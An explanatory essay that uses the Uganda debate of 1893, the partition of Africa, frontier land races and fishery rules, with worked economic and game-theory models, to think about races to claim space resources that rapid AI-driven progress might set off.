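# Land rushes, colonial scrambles and fishery races as models of claiming resources ahead of rivals

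## What is anticipatory claiming, and why are past rushes compared with a future after advanced AI?

Anticipatory claiming means taking control of a resource before it is worth using, because the claimant expects it to run short or a rival to get there first. European governments did this across Africa in the late nineteenth century. Settlers did it in Oklahoma, where the United States government opened land to whoever reached a plot first. Fishing fleets do something close to it on the high seas, the waters beyond any state's jurisdiction, when they catch fish they might otherwise leave to grow. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect similar behaviour in space if advanced AI quickly brings the energy and matter of the solar system, and later of other stars, within reach.

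Lord Rosebery, the British Foreign Secretary, described the practice at a Colonial Institute banquet in London on 1 March 1893. Critics held that the Empire was large enough. Rosebery answered that this would be true "if the world were elastic", but it was not, so Britain was "pegging out claims for the future". In mining, pegging out a claim means driving stakes into the corners of a plot to mark it as one's own before digging. Rosebery wanted the country to think about "not what we want now, but what we shall want in the future", and about lands that somebody was bound to develop, "either by ourselves or some other nation".

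The passage is in Hansard, the official record of debates in Parliament, because Henry Labouchere, a Radical opponent from Rosebery's own Liberal party, read it out in the House of Commons later that month. The New Zealand Herald's *Imperial Federation*, a cable report of 4 March, gives the key phrase in the same words. Labouchere and the Conservative Arthur Balfour both changed "the future" to "posterity".

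Labouchere was referring to Uganda. A British chartered company had gone in, found it a bad speculation and decided to leave, and the government had sent a commissioner, Sir Gerald Portal, to report on what to do next. Labouchere moved to strike the £5,000 cost of the mission. Uganda lay 600 miles from the sea, he said, and sending goods there cost £300 a ton. A railway would cost £3,000,000 and carry no more than half a dozen trainloads of goods a year. Over six years Britain had pegged out African territory larger than Europe, with perhaps 100 or 200 real settlers in it.

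These are an opponent's figures, and a supporter of the claim put the cost of the railway at £2,500,000. But the supporters hardly disputed that Uganda was worth little at the time. They wanted the land for what it would be worth later. One conceded that it had no great commercial value and asked the House to consider what might happen once it was further developed. Another distinguished what the region could already supply, such as ivory, rubber and hides, from the cotton, coffee and tea that it might grow after some years of labour.

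### Claim, use and rent

A claim is an assertion of an exclusive right to a resource. For example, a villager might tie a ribbon round a bramble bush beside a public lane in June, while the berries are green, and tell her neighbours that the bush is hers. Use is a separate act that happens in August, when she picks and eats the berries.

First possession is the rule that whoever takes a resource first owns it. Open access is a condition in which nobody can keep anybody else from the resource. The two often occur together and are easy to confuse. When berries grow along a public lane, open access means that anyone may pick them, and first possession means that each picker owns the berries they have picked. Both were at issue in an arbitration over the fur seals of the Bering Sea, which considered whether the United States had any property in the seals once they swam beyond the three-mile limit.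 If it had none, sealers of any nation could hunt the herd, and each seal would belong to the ship that took it.

In economics, rent is what a resource is worth beyond the cost of obtaining and using it. If a basket of berries sells for £10 and the afternoon spent picking them is worth £6, the rent is £4. By Labouchere's figures, Uganda yielded no rent in 1893, because transport would have used up the value of nearly anything a trader could carry. Anyone who claimed it for profit was betting that a railway or better medicine would one day make the rent positive.

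Another reason to claim land that yields nothing is to keep a rival out. A claim made mainly for this purpose is called preclusive. The villager makes one if she ties a ribbon round a bush she never means to pick, so that her neighbour cannot make jam from it. Labouchere suspected the government of this, saying that perhaps the object was "to prevent others going there".

How much it costs to claim a resource without using it depends on the rules. A writer in The Spectator, reporting the speech on 4 March, thought the mining phrase apt but pointed out that Australian miner's law also required a man to work the claim he had pegged out, or another miner could "jump" it, meaning take it over. The writer feared that Britain would annex kingdoms and then neither govern nor improve them. A duty to work the claim makes early claiming expensive, because the claimant must start spending long before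 there is any rent to collect. Labouchere used the same slang more harshly. In his view, Britain had jumped its African claims rather than pegged them out. People were already living on the land, which the image of a miner on an empty field leaves out.

### Scarcity, rivals and closing rules

Three different expectations can send people out to claim early, and Rosebery's few sentences contain two of them.

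His remark about elasticity is that land is scarce because its supply is fixed while demand for it will grow, so whoever has none by then will go short. Scarcity on its own is a reason to ration. A man alone on an island with limited food has no reason to put his name on it. Scarcity becomes a reason to claim only when other people will draw on the same supply, even if nobody can yet say who they are.

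Rosebery's phrase "some other nation" refers to a rival, and a claimant can fear a rival even where the resource itself is plentiful or poor. Supporters of keeping Uganda quoted a letter to The Times by Frederick Holmwood, a former consul general at Zanzibar, who was concerned about the Nile. He wrote that a power holding its head waters could divert the river with a few fairly simple engineering works and turn the lower Nile provinces of Egypt, where Britain was already established, into desert. This argument for keeping Uganda did not depend on whether the country could grow coffee.

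The third expectation is that a rule will close access. The villager hears that the parish will fence the lane in July, so she strips the hedge in June. Announcing a limit before it takes force can thus cause the taking it was meant to prevent. A similar motive was at work in 1893. Frederick Lugard reports in *The Rise of Our East African Empire* (1893) that the British chambers of commerce unanimously urged Britain to keep East Africa, and that the presidents of the London and Liverpool chambers wanted new outlets for trade "in view of the hostile tariffs" that British goods were meeting everywhere. Lugard was hardly neutral, since he had served the company in Uganda. The case also differs from the fence, because a tariff closes a market but leaves land open to claim. But the merchants were still reasoning about rules, since no foreign government could raise a tariff against them in British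 territory.

Separating the motives matters because different things would calm each claimant. Someone who fears scarcity will relax if more of the resource, or a substitute for it, turns up. That won't reassure someone who fears a rival, who needs a promise from the rival and a way to check it. Someone rushing to beat a rule will stop if the authority drops the rule or imposes it without notice. In practice, claimants tend to hold several of these motives at once and cite the most respectable one, so their speeches are weak evidence of which one moved them.

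### A century in a decade

Nobody has yet rushed to claim asteroids, and the comparison with past rushes comes from a forecast of rapid technical change. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably produce a century of technical progress in less than ten years. They list races to grab resources beyond Earth among the "grand challenges" that would follow, meaning developments that force important, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession.

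Their argument is about growth rates. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while AI effort grows much faster. They estimate that each year the computing power available for running AI systems rises about 2.5-fold and the cost of running a system of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these trends increase the number of such systems the world can run about 25-fold a year. This hardly affects total research effort while AI does only a small part of research. But if AI effort came to equal human effort and the trends continued, the total would be about thirteen times as large a year later, because the human half would have grown by a few per cent and the AI half 25-fold.

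The forecast depends heavily on the trends continuing. The estimates date from early 2025, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest training runs to meet limits on electrical power and other inputs, probably well within a decade. They also expect uneven progress, quick in mathematics and computer science and slower wherever research depends on expensive or lengthy experiments. Building mines and power stations in orbit looks more like the slower kind of work. Reaching space resources (the energy, matter and positions in orbit and beyond) therefore depends on explosive industrial growth as well as fast research, and they claim that this growth would happen too.

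*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the years from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Human thought and negotiation would not speed up to match. The paper compares the result to a world in which technology advances at its usual rate but everybody is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. As in a land rush, governments in that position would have to settle who may own what in space with very little time to think, while their rivals hurried too.

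### The long reflection

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had proposed a much slower order of events in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. Humanity would first reduce the risk of destroying itself to a low level and find a way to keep it there. It would then work out what sort of future is worth aiming for, during a period Ord calls the long reflection, and only afterwards start building that future on a large scale. Ordinary life would go on during the reflection, and people would not have to settle every question in ethics. But Ord wants humanity to be reasonably confident of its direction before it takes any step that nobody can undo.

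The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, took up the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He pictures a stable world, safe from catastrophe, in which people can argue about what a flourishing society would be. He doubts anything quite like it will happen and treats it as an ideal to approximate.

Dividing up the stars may well be irreversible. A long reflection beforehand would require every party able to reach the resources to hold back at the same time, and rivals might not wait. Even a government that would prefer to wait has reason to claim if it thinks another will not. In a later paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse also write that by default "we simply won't have time for extended deliberation".

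The Uganda debate contained a small version of this dispute. The member for Dumfries, who had no objection to a larger Empire, proposed that Britain withdraw and, if it ever took the country, do so later, when it was better placed to occupy it. Opponents answered that some other power might come in the meantime, and that the opportunity, "once lost, could never be recovered". The advocates of waiting lost, and by 1 June 1894 the House of Lords was discussing the "Protectorate of Uganda", as Hansard records.

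Fear of rivals was only part of the case for staying in Uganda. Speakers also cited the slave trade, the safety of missionaries and the treaties that the company had signed. Doubt about waiting is a reason to claim a resource only if losing it to a rival seems worse than the trouble of taking it. It did not seem worse to Labouchere, who said he would have been glad to see Uganda go to the Germans.

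The episode does suggest that a plan for a long reflection would have to address claims as well as use. People claim resources years before they use them, so a pause that banned only the use of space resources would not stop the race to claim them.

### Five questions

Africa, Oklahoma and the high seas differ in almost every way. Asking the same five questions about each makes it easier to see which differences matter for space. Uganda in 1893 illustrates the kind of answer these questions produce.

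Uganda was a three-month walk from the coast, but army officers had just surveyed a railway of about 660 miles that would make it reachable. For space, the equivalent would be whatever AI invented.

Rosebery expected a shortage of land that no other power had yet taken, while the chambers of commerce expected a shortage of markets.

A race to claim resources can start from something rivals have done or from a guess about what they will do. Members of Parliament cited an expedition from the Congo Free State that had crossed the British zone to the upper Nile, and also Holmwood's opinion of what foreign powers would do next. An inspector or a treaty can correct a false report about an expedition much more easily than a false belief about intentions.

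It was unclear what counted as a claim. Uganda lay in a British "sphere of influence", which according to Labouchere meant only that Germany had promised not to set up a protectorate there. The company had also made treaties with African rulers, 83 of which the Foreign Office had approved, but Rosebery himself called it "a moot point" whether the approval bound the government to anything.

British taxpayers paid for Portal's mission and the railway survey, but people in Africa also bore the burden. Porters carried Portal's stores inland, and an opponent of the mission said that these men were slaves. A supporter answered with a letter in which Holmwood conceded that a large proportion of the porters on such expeditions were slaves "in a technical sense" but argued that those who paid their owners a share of their wages still kept much more than they would have earned from ordinary work. The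 member for Dumfries said that Lugard had ended the fighting between Uganda's religious factions with the loss of 300 or 400 lives.

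## Why do people claim a resource before it is worth using?

The supporters of keeping Uganda wanted to spend money at once on land that might pay decades later. An investor would normally wait, because the money could earn interest in the meantime. Economists explain that claiming early can still be rational, because a person who waits for the right moment may find somebody else already there. Each contender therefore moves a little earlier than the last.

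Barzel (1968), in *Optimal timing of innovations*, explained why firms may bring out an invention too early. Haddock, in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (1986), applied the same reasoning to a plot of land on the American frontier. Anderson and Hill (1990), in *The Race for Property Rights*, criticised homesteading, which gave public land to settlers who lived on it, for setting off wasteful races.

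Lueck (1995), in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law*, pointed out that first possession can destroy rent in two ways, depending on what the first taker gets. If the first person to claim a herd of bison owns the whole herd, people race to claim it, but the race doesn't harm the animals. If each hunter owns only the animals he has shot, the hunters shoot too many, much as fleets on the high seas catch too many fish. The rest of this section is about races to claim a whole resource.

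### A plot with a secure owner

Suppose an empty plot would yield £1 a year now, after the farmer has paid for seed and labour. The yield grows by 3 per cent a year because people are moving into the region. Anyone can claim the plot forever by spending £100 once to clear and fence it. Money earns 5 per cent a year elsewhere. These figures are invented, but the equations come from *Property Law* (Lueck and Miceli, 2004), a survey of the economics of ownership.

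Someone with the sole right to claim the plot can do so whenever she likes. Each year she waits, she earns £5 of interest on the £100 that claiming would cost and gives up that year's yield, which is now £1. So she should wait until the yield reaches £5, which is the interest rate times the cost of claiming.

If the yield grows continuously at 3 per cent a year, it is e^(0.03t) pounds after t years. It reaches 5 pounds when t = ln 5 ÷ 0.03 = 1.609 ÷ 0.03, or about 53.6, so she claims in year 54.

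The value of this plan depends on the value of a yield that goes on forever. At 5 per cent interest, a constant yield of £5 a year is worth £5 ÷ 0.05 = £100, because £100 in the bank would earn the same. If the yield grows by 3 per cent a year, the divisor is the interest rate minus the growth rate, 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02, so the land is worth fifty times its current yield. When the yield reaches £5, the plot is worth £250, and the owner gains £150 after paying £100. That gain is more than fifty years away. About £10 in the bank today would grow to £150 by then, so her right to the plot is worth about £10 now.

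Claiming at other dates brings her less:

| Year of claim | Yield that year | Value of the land that year | Gain in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £1.35 | £67 | −£20 |
| 23 | £1.99 | £100 | £0 |
| 40 | £3.32 | £166 | £9 |
| 54 | £5.05 | £253 | £10 |
| 70 | £8.17 | £408 | £9 |

Being late costs her little. If she forgets about the plot until year 70, she loses only about a tenth of the gain.

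### The same plot with racers

Suppose anyone can claim the plot, and all the contenders have the same costs and information. Nobody can wait until year 54, because a rival could claim it in year 53 and make nearly as much. Someone else would then do better to claim it in year 52, and so on, until claiming any earlier would mean a loss.

That happens when the land is worth exactly what it costs to claim. The land is worth fifty times its yield, so its value reaches the £100 cost when the yield is £2. Solving e^(0.03t) = 2 gives t = ln 2 ÷ 0.03, or about 23.1. The racers claim in year 23, thirty years before a secure owner would.

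The winner has then tied up £100, which could have earned £5 a year, in land that yields £2. He loses money every year until the yield passes £5 in year 54, and the later surplus just repays the earlier losses. The race has destroyed the whole £10 profit from waiting, although nobody has fought and the soil is unharmed. Rent dissipation of this kind is hard to spot because a visitor would see only a farm and a farmer breaking even.

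Haddock's example, adapted from Barzel, works the same way. Certain tools and labour produce 200 a year on a farm in the East. On an empty plot in the West, their output would rise by 10 a year and reach 200 in some future year. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, first possession brings a settler to the western plot ten years too soon, when it produces only 100.

In both examples the date of the race depends heavily on what people expect. Suppose that contenders for the £100 plot come to believe its yield will grow by 4 per cent a year instead of 3. The gap between interest and growth halves to 0.01, so the land is worth a hundred times its yield. A plot yielding £1 is now worth £100, and the racers claim it today. The change in expectations brings the race forward by 23 years, but it would bring a secure owner's claim forward by only 14, from year 54 to year 40. A railway survey can therefore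 start a rush by raising expected growth, even if the land's current yield has not changed.

A mistaken forecast can also start a rush. A contender who expects 4 per cent growth when the true figure is 3 will pay £100 for a plot worth £50. Haddock explains that a contender who knows his own estimate but not his rivals' may claim as soon as he expects to break even, without waiting to check his figures, because he fears that their estimates are as high. The most optimistic contender then determines when the resource is claimed.

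Timing also depends on what counts as a claim. In the example, the claimant has to clear and fence the land, so claiming and using begin together. If driving in a £1 stake were enough, the claimant could leave the land empty until year 54 and farm it at the right time. But the right to do that is worth £10 today, so contenders would race to plant the stake. Had they known about the land, they would have done so some 47 years ago, when the right was worth only £1. A cheap claim therefore brings claiming forward without bringing use forward. A duty to work the claim, as in Australian miner's law, delays claiming but makes the work start too soon.

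### Unequal contenders

Racing wipes out the whole gain only when the contenders are equal. Suppose one of them can claim the plot for £80, perhaps because she already lives nearby, while everyone else must pay £100. The others still break even in year 23, so she has to claim just before then. She pays £80 for land worth £100 and keeps £20, which is worth about £6 today. With a secure right she would have waited until year 46 and gained about £12, so she loses roughly half her gain to the race.

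If she could claim for £40, she would lose nothing by racing. Her best date to claim would be when the yield reached £2, which is 5 per cent of £40, and her rivals break even in that same year. Her loss depends on how close the runner-up is, not on how many people are behind the runner-up. Two equal contenders waste the whole gain from the land, but little is wasted when one contender is far ahead, even of a large field. Lueck and Miceli note that other advantages, such as being able to get more out of the land, have the same effect.

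A lead may not last, because rivals can pay for whatever made the favourite's costs low, and over time they learn to copy it. In the example, everyone who could cut the cost to £80 would do so, and the race among them would end in year 16, again with no gain for anybody. Lueck and Miceli doubt that this happens completely, because some advantages come from talent or luck, which rivals can't buy.

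Lueck interprets much of property law as a response to races to claim resources. Courts and legislatures tend to accept a claim early and with little effort required, while one person is still clearly ahead, which ends the race before many rivals join.

A government that already owns the plot can also avoid the race by selling it. At an auction today, bidders would offer up to £10, and the winner, no longer facing rivals, would wait until year 54. Haddock recommends such sales for land. Lueck and Miceli are more cautious because the state must first establish its own title, then police the land and run the sale, which together may cost more than the race would have wasted.

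The remedy is even weaker between states. Haddock remarks in a footnote that the power to take title and auction it is itself valuable, so governments will compete for that power, and "mightiest possession" will decide who gets it.

### Claims that keep a rival out

The claimants discussed so far want the plot for what it will produce, but a government that makes a preclusive claim, one meant to keep rivals out, may have no use for the land at all. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple explanation of why it claims the land anyway.

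Two powers, A and B, border an empty territory. Each must decide whether to claim it or wait, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are scores for how well each power does, and higher is better. The score for claiming alone can take two values, and the outcome depends on which one applies.

| | B waits | B claims |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3 each | A gets 0; B gets 4 (or 2) |
| **A claims** | A gets 4 (or 2); B gets 0 | 1 each |

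When claiming alone scores 4, A does better by claiming whatever B does. If B waits, A gets 4 by claiming and 3 by waiting. If B claims, A gets 1 by claiming and 0 by waiting. The same is true for B, so both claim and each gets 1, although each would have had 3 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

With a score of 2 for claiming alone, A does best by doing whatever B does. If B waits, A scores 3 by waiting and 2 by claiming. If B claims, A scores 0 by waiting and 1 by claiming. This is a game of trust, because both powers would like the territory left empty but either will claim it if it fears that the other is about to. If p is the chance that B waits, A scores an average of 3p by waiting and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, by claiming. Waiting is better whenever p is more than one half. So A will claim territory it has no wish to own if it thinks B is more likely than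 not to claim it.

In the game of trust, an assurance from B can change A's mind because it can raise p above one half, and once A waits, B has no reason to break its word. The assurance has no effect in the prisoner's dilemma, because even if A is certain that B will wait, A scores 4 by claiming and only 3 by waiting. Both sides will claim unless something changes the scores, such as a penalty of more than 1 for claiming, or the prospect of losing a neighbour's cooperation later.

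Even in the game of trust, a promise to wait may not be enough. If B secretly plans to claim, it gets 2 when A waits and only 1 when A claims too, so it would still promise to wait. A needs something it can check, such as an inspector on the ground or a border post that B has visibly given up.

The arguments over Uganda involved both games. Guarding the Nile required only that no hostile power hold Uganda, so a reliable promise from rival powers to stay out might have been enough. The chambers of commerce wanted Uganda for its markets, which such a promise could not have provided.

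### The gap between a right and its enforcement

The race and the table both depend on a claim holding once it is made, but on a frontier it often doesn't. *De Facto and De Jure Property Rights* (Alston, Harris and Mueller, 2010) compares nineteenth-century land settlement in eastern Australia, the American Great Plains and the coffee frontier of Brazil. It distinguishes de facto rights, which settlers define for themselves, from de jure rights, which a government defines in law. Its main finding is that the longer a government takes to enforce the rights it has defined, the greater the potential for waste and above all for violence. During the delay, one group occupies land to which another has legal title, and each spends money or uses force to secure its claim.

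From the late 1820s, Australian sheep farmers known as squatters moved beyond the legal limits of settlement in New South Wales and took runs averaging 24,000 to 34,000 acres. They had no title and their boundaries were vague, yet Alston and colleagues find little conflict between them. Fighting might have led the authorities to evict them all, or provoked the Aboriginal peoples whose country they had entered and who were at first stronger. So they settled disputes by arbitration, with each party naming one neighbour and those two choosing a third. In the New England district, a run left without sheep for six months counted as abandoned.

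The squatters later won licences and then leases. In the 1860s, however, the colonial parliaments let anyone select up to 320 acres, including parts of the squatters' runs, at £1 an acre and before the land was surveyed. In New South Wales the surveyors were nine to twelve months behind. Squatters took advantage of the delay by paying employees to select parts of their runs and sell them back, known as dummying, or by selecting the land along the water so that the rest was useless to anyone else, known as peacocking. An official inquiry of 1883, which Alston and colleagues cite, found only 27 per cent of selectors still on the land.

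Some of that failure came from the climate, since much of the land was too dry for small farms. The delay clearly led to waste, but to hardly any bloodshed among the settlers between 1860 and 1884. Alston and colleagues attribute this to the squatters' wealth and influence, which let them win by other means. But they also note substantial evidence of violence by white settlers against Aboriginal people as the squatters' numbers grew. British policy was supposed to protect Aboriginal people, but the government did not enforce that right either.

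Cattle ranchers on the American plains also kept order among themselves for a time. They had to cooperate to round up their scattered herds twice a year, and an association could shut out a newcomer by refusing him a place in the roundup. On one ranch the right to use the range sold for as much as $200,000 in 1884, not counting the land or the cattle, so competition had not destroyed all the rent. Settlers in Brazil depended less on one another and more often defended their claims by force.

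The need to cooperate lowers the score for claiming alone in the table, because a rancher who takes his neighbour's grass in spring has nobody to help with his cattle in the autumn. Three frontiers are too few to show how much of the violence comes from delay and how much from a lack of ties between neighbours, and the two with the best-documented delays had little fighting among claimants.

### Limits of the racing model

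People can race for a future yield only if they see it coming. Before Colonel Drake struck oil at Titusville, Pennsylvania, in August 1859, crude oil was mostly a nuisance to farmers, as *Property Rights in Energy* recounts, and hardly anyone tried to define who owned it. People began to claim it once refining had made it valuable. The model assumes perfect foresight, so it predicts that they would have claimed the seeps long before then.

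Uncertainty can also make contenders hold back. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014), in *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly*, analyse two firms that may enter a growing market. Their rivalry can be a race to be first or a war of attrition, in which each hopes the other will go first and bear the cost of finding out. A war of attrition is more likely when demand is hard to predict. This fits markets where a latecomer can copy the pioneer better than it fits a single plot of land, where the first claimant leaves nothing to copy. The same caution applies to a model by Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, in which the firm that enters later with a better product earns more and the race uses up none of the rent.

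Economists also disagree about how much real races have wasted. Lueck and Miceli cite Anderson and Hill among those who find homesteading wasteful, but they also cite researchers who think the losses from racing were minimal in homesteading, mining and the radio spectrum. The Oklahoma runs offer a chance to measure such losses directly.

People disagree partly because they count different things. The sums above include only what the claimant earns and spends, but an early settler may benefit others without being paid for it. Leonard and Libecap, in *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource*, studied the rule in the dry western states that gave a lasting water right to whoever first put the water to use. Nobody knew at first where the best places to divert a stream were, and they credit the rule with encouraging a valuable search for them. Lueck and Miceli cite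 an argument by Douglas Allen that governments often gave frontier land to homesteaders because they could not protect it well enough to get a good price at auction. Settlers living on the land do some of the protecting themselves.

Benefits of this kind can make a race better than secure ownership. Suppose that a farm on the £100 plot is worth £3 a year to the neighbours, who gain a road and some company. In year 23, when the yield is £2, the total benefit is £5, exactly the interest on the cost. Racers settle the land that year, which is the best time for the district as a whole, while a secure owner would wait another 31 years, until year 54. Racers still make no profit, but in today's money the neighbours gain about £19 from the race. If the owner waits, she and the neighbours together gain about £14.

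The sum should also include harm to others. The model assumes an empty plot, but frontiers were seldom empty. Haddock observes that American law could treat the interior as unowned only because it did not recognise the Indians, who had possessed it first, as owners. If a family already took £2 a year from the plot, a claimant who drove them off in year 23 would make nothing for himself and destroy £40 of value, which is what that income is worth at 5 per cent.

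## Why was Africa partitioned so quickly after 1880?

Lord Salisbury, then the British prime minister, told an audience in Glasgow in May 1891 that nobody had thought about Africa when he left the Foreign Office in 1880, but that the nations of Europe were almost quarrelling over it when he came back in 1885. He said he did not exactly know what had caused the change, and historians have debated it since.

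On maps, Europeans ruled about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and about nine-tenths by 1914, when Ethiopia and Liberia were the only sizeable independent states left. The 1914 figure includes much land where no European official had yet collected a tax. Governments drew most of the colonial borders between 1884 and 1898, before most of the railways, mines and plantations existed.

### From the coast to the upper Nile

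Before 1880 Europeans held little of Africa beyond its coasts. The main exceptions were the Cape in the south, where Dutch settlement began in 1652, and Algeria in the north, which France had been conquering since 1830. In 1865 a committee in London argued for giving up all but one of Britain's West African settlements, although officials were enlarging them at the time.

Leopold II, king of the Belgians, wanted a colony, though his ministers did not. In 1876 he founded an association in Brussels with scientific and humanitarian aims, and the next year he wrote to his ambassador in London that he did not want to miss a good chance of a slice of the African cake. In 1879 he sent the explorer Henry Morton Stanley up the Congo to build stations and a road past the rapids. Pierre Savorgnan de Brazza, a French naval officer, took a more northerly route and reached the pool above the rapids before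 Stanley. In September 1880 Brazza signed a treaty with the Makoko, the ruler of the Tio people, that put the Makoko's country under French protection. Brazza had no clear authority to sign, and France did not ratify the treaty for two years.

France took Tunisia in the spring of 1881, partly to keep it from Italy. Britain and France had been supervising Egypt's finances together, but when a revolt led by army officers threatened that arrangement, the French Chamber of Deputies refused to fund an expedition. Britain invaded alone and won in September 1882. About ten weeks later the Chamber approved Brazza's treaty.

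Germany had no African colonies at the start of 1884. Between April 1884 and February 1885 it declared protectorates over parts of South-West Africa, Togo, Cameroon and East Africa. During those months the powers met in Berlin to settle rules for trade on the Congo and the Niger and for new claims on the coast. Britain proclaimed a protectorate over the coast around the Niger delta on 5 June 1885.

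Britain and Germany divided much of East Africa into spheres of influence in 1886 and made a second agreement on 1 July 1890. Germany gave up its claims to Uganda and the upper Nile and accepted a British protectorate over Zanzibar. In exchange, it received Heligoland, a small island in the North Sea, and a strip of land giving South-West Africa access to the Zambezi.

The agreement did not bind France. In July 1898 Captain Jean-Baptiste Marchand reached Fashoda, a decaying fort on the White Nile, with 132 soldiers after travelling for about two years from the Atlantic coast. Herbert Kitchener arrived in September with 1,500 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops. Both governments prepared for war until France ordered Marchand to leave in November.

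### Quinine, steam and rifles

Malaria had long kept most Europeans out of the interior. In 1841 the British government sent steamers up the Niger to sign treaties against slavery and look for land to farm, and fever killed more than 40 of the 150 or so Europeans aboard. In 1854 William Baikie took another steamer up the river, gave his crew quinine every day and brought all the Europeans back alive.

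The other inventions arrived over several decades. European armies adopted breech-loading rifles, which a soldier can reload quickly while lying down, in the late 1860s and early 1870s. A telegraph cable reached Zanzibar and Natal in 1879, but most of the West African coast had none until 1885 or 1886. Hiram Maxim was still demonstrating his machine gun in 1884, too late to affect the treaties signed that year. At Omdurman in 1898, Kitchener's army used Maxims, artillery and rifles to kill about 10,000 Sudanese, and lost fewer than 50 men.

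These dates fit the start of the scramble poorly. Quinine and river steamers had already been available for a generation, while the Maxim gun and the West African cable came after the first claims. Quinine did not make campaigns safe either. The French force that conquered Madagascar in 1895 lost about 25 men in action and more than 5,000 to disease. Frankema, Williamson and Woltjer (2018), in *An Economic Rationale for the West African Scramble*, conclude that cheaper conquest made the partition feasible "but not necessarily desirable".

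Expectations of technology may have mattered more than the technology already in place. Gresham College's lecture *Great Britain and the 'Scramble for Africa'* links the belief in Africa's endless possibilities to the steamship, the telegraph and above all the railway. Hardly any of those railways existed yet. French engineers were surveying a line from Senegal to the Niger in 1879, but trains from the upper Senegal did not reach the Niger until 1904. In the racing model, such an expectation is enough to prompt an earlier claim. The lecture adds that the American frontier was closing and that people sometimes spoke of Africa as the "new America".

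### The route to India

Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher, with Alice Denny, gave the best-known explanation in *Africa and the Victorians* (1961). They argued that British ministers cared little for Africa itself but wanted to protect the route to India, which since 1869 had run through the Suez Canal. The breakdown of order in Egypt forced them to occupy it, and holding Egypt obliged them to keep other powers away from the Nile, as far upriver as Uganda. The French, resentful over Egypt, looked for compensation in West Africa. As a post on an LSE blog notes, William Langer had put forward the Nile argument in the 1930s.

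Much of what Britain did fits the view that it was protecting its route to India. In 1890 Salisbury gave Germany the North Sea island of Heligoland to get it away from the upper Nile, and in 1898 he was ready to fight France over Fashoda, a fort on the upper Nile with no commercial value. In West Africa, where the route to India was not at risk, he conceded large areas to France.

The theory explains the beginning of the scramble less well. The French government prepared its advance into the West African interior between 1876 and 1879, at least three years before British troops landed in Egypt. By then it was willing to make political as well as commercial claims there, and to pay for soldiers to back them. Resentment over Egypt may explain why the Chamber approved the Makoko treaty so promptly, but it cannot explain a policy that was already under way.

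Some historians also doubt that Britain entered Egypt for the reasons that Robinson and Gallagher gave. Hopkins, in *The Victorians and Africa*, argues that research since 1961 does not support their picture of a reluctant government protecting the canal from disorder. He looks for the causes in Britain and denies that the occupation set off the scramble in West and East Africa. Madagascar is also hard to reconcile with their account. The island lies near the older sea route to India around the Cape, yet Sethia (1981), in *British Colonial Policy and the Decision to Abandon Madagascar to the French*, places Britain's decision to leave it to France in 1882–83, when the route to India was supposedly ministers' main concern. A defender could reply that the canal had made the Cape route less important.

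### Trade and prices

Robinson and Gallagher could dismiss trade as a cause of the partition because Britain's trade with tropical Africa was tiny. Frankema and colleagues assembled a new set of trade records and found that this was true of Britain but not of France. The table gives each region's percentage share of all exports from British possessions to Britain and from French possessions to France.

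| | 1860s | 1870s | 1880s | 1890s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Africa's share, Britain | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| West Africa's share, France | 13.0 | 9.4 | 15.4 | 7.6 |
| East Africa's share, Britain | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| East Africa's share, France | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

France therefore had much more reason than Britain to care about West Africa, which may be why it moved into the interior first. French spending on forts also followed trade. In the 1850s the French rebuilt one fort on the Senegal river and added another to break Moorish control of the trade in gum, which European factories used as an adhesive. In the 1860s they built three more as the groundnut trade grew, while they cut spending on forts farther along the coast, where trade was shrinking.

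The price of West Africa's exports had also risen relative to the price of its imports. Frankema and colleagues found that this ratio, called the terms of trade, rose by 1.9 per cent a year between 1835 and 1885, faster than income per head was growing in Britain.

Between 1853 and 1885, the buying power of French West Africa's exports grew by 4.96 per cent a year, enough to multiply it almost fivefold. Better prices account for 55 per cent of this growth. Export prices rose by 1.67 per cent a year and import prices fell by 1.06 per cent, so the terms of trade improved by 2.73 per cent a year. The rest came from the quantity exported, which grew by 2.23 per cent a year. The buying power of British West Africa's exports grew by 4.65 per cent a year, and prices account for about a third of that growth.

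In the 1970s Hopkins had argued nearly the reverse. He held that the price of palm oil fell after the 1860s, African rulers fought over shrinking revenues and imposed new tolls, and European merchants asked their governments to step in. Frankema and colleagues agree that the price of palm oil fell relative to imports, but they find that the prices of gum and groundnuts, the main French trades, kept rising until the mid-1880s. Both accounts could hold in different places, since palm oil came mostly from areas where the British traded. But Ade Ajayi and Ralph Austen objected that the wars Hopkins had in mind, among the Yoruba of what is now Nigeria, had little to do with overseas trade, which supplied only a small part of the local surplus.

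Merchants in Bordeaux lobbied for expansion while trade in Europe was depressed and trade with West Africa was growing. They and the railway's supporters also believed that the savannah states held riches, especially gold, that did not exist. Even their better-founded hopes for trade were soon disappointed. The terms of trade peaked in the mid-1880s, as the partition began, and by 1939 West Africa had lost all its gains since the early 1800s. Exports kept growing because railways opened up new areas, but the buying power of French West Africa's exports grew by only 1.98 per cent a year between 1885 and 1929, less than half the earlier rate. The French conquest also hurt trade, as exports fell sharply during the campaigns.

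Trade explains the partition of East Africa much less well. When Britain and Germany divided the region in 1886 and 1890, it accounted for almost none of British or French colonial trade, so any commercial motive must have rested on expected future trade.

### Diplomats and men on the spot

G. N. Sanderson, a historian of the Nile rivalry, gave more weight in the 1970s to relations among the European powers. For much of the century the Royal Navy had dominated the African coast, so Britain could trade there without governing, and rivals had little prospect of defying it. That arrangement broke down around 1880, as France became bolder and Britain, occupying Egypt alone, needed German support to manage Egypt's debts. Bismarck could then claim territory at little risk.

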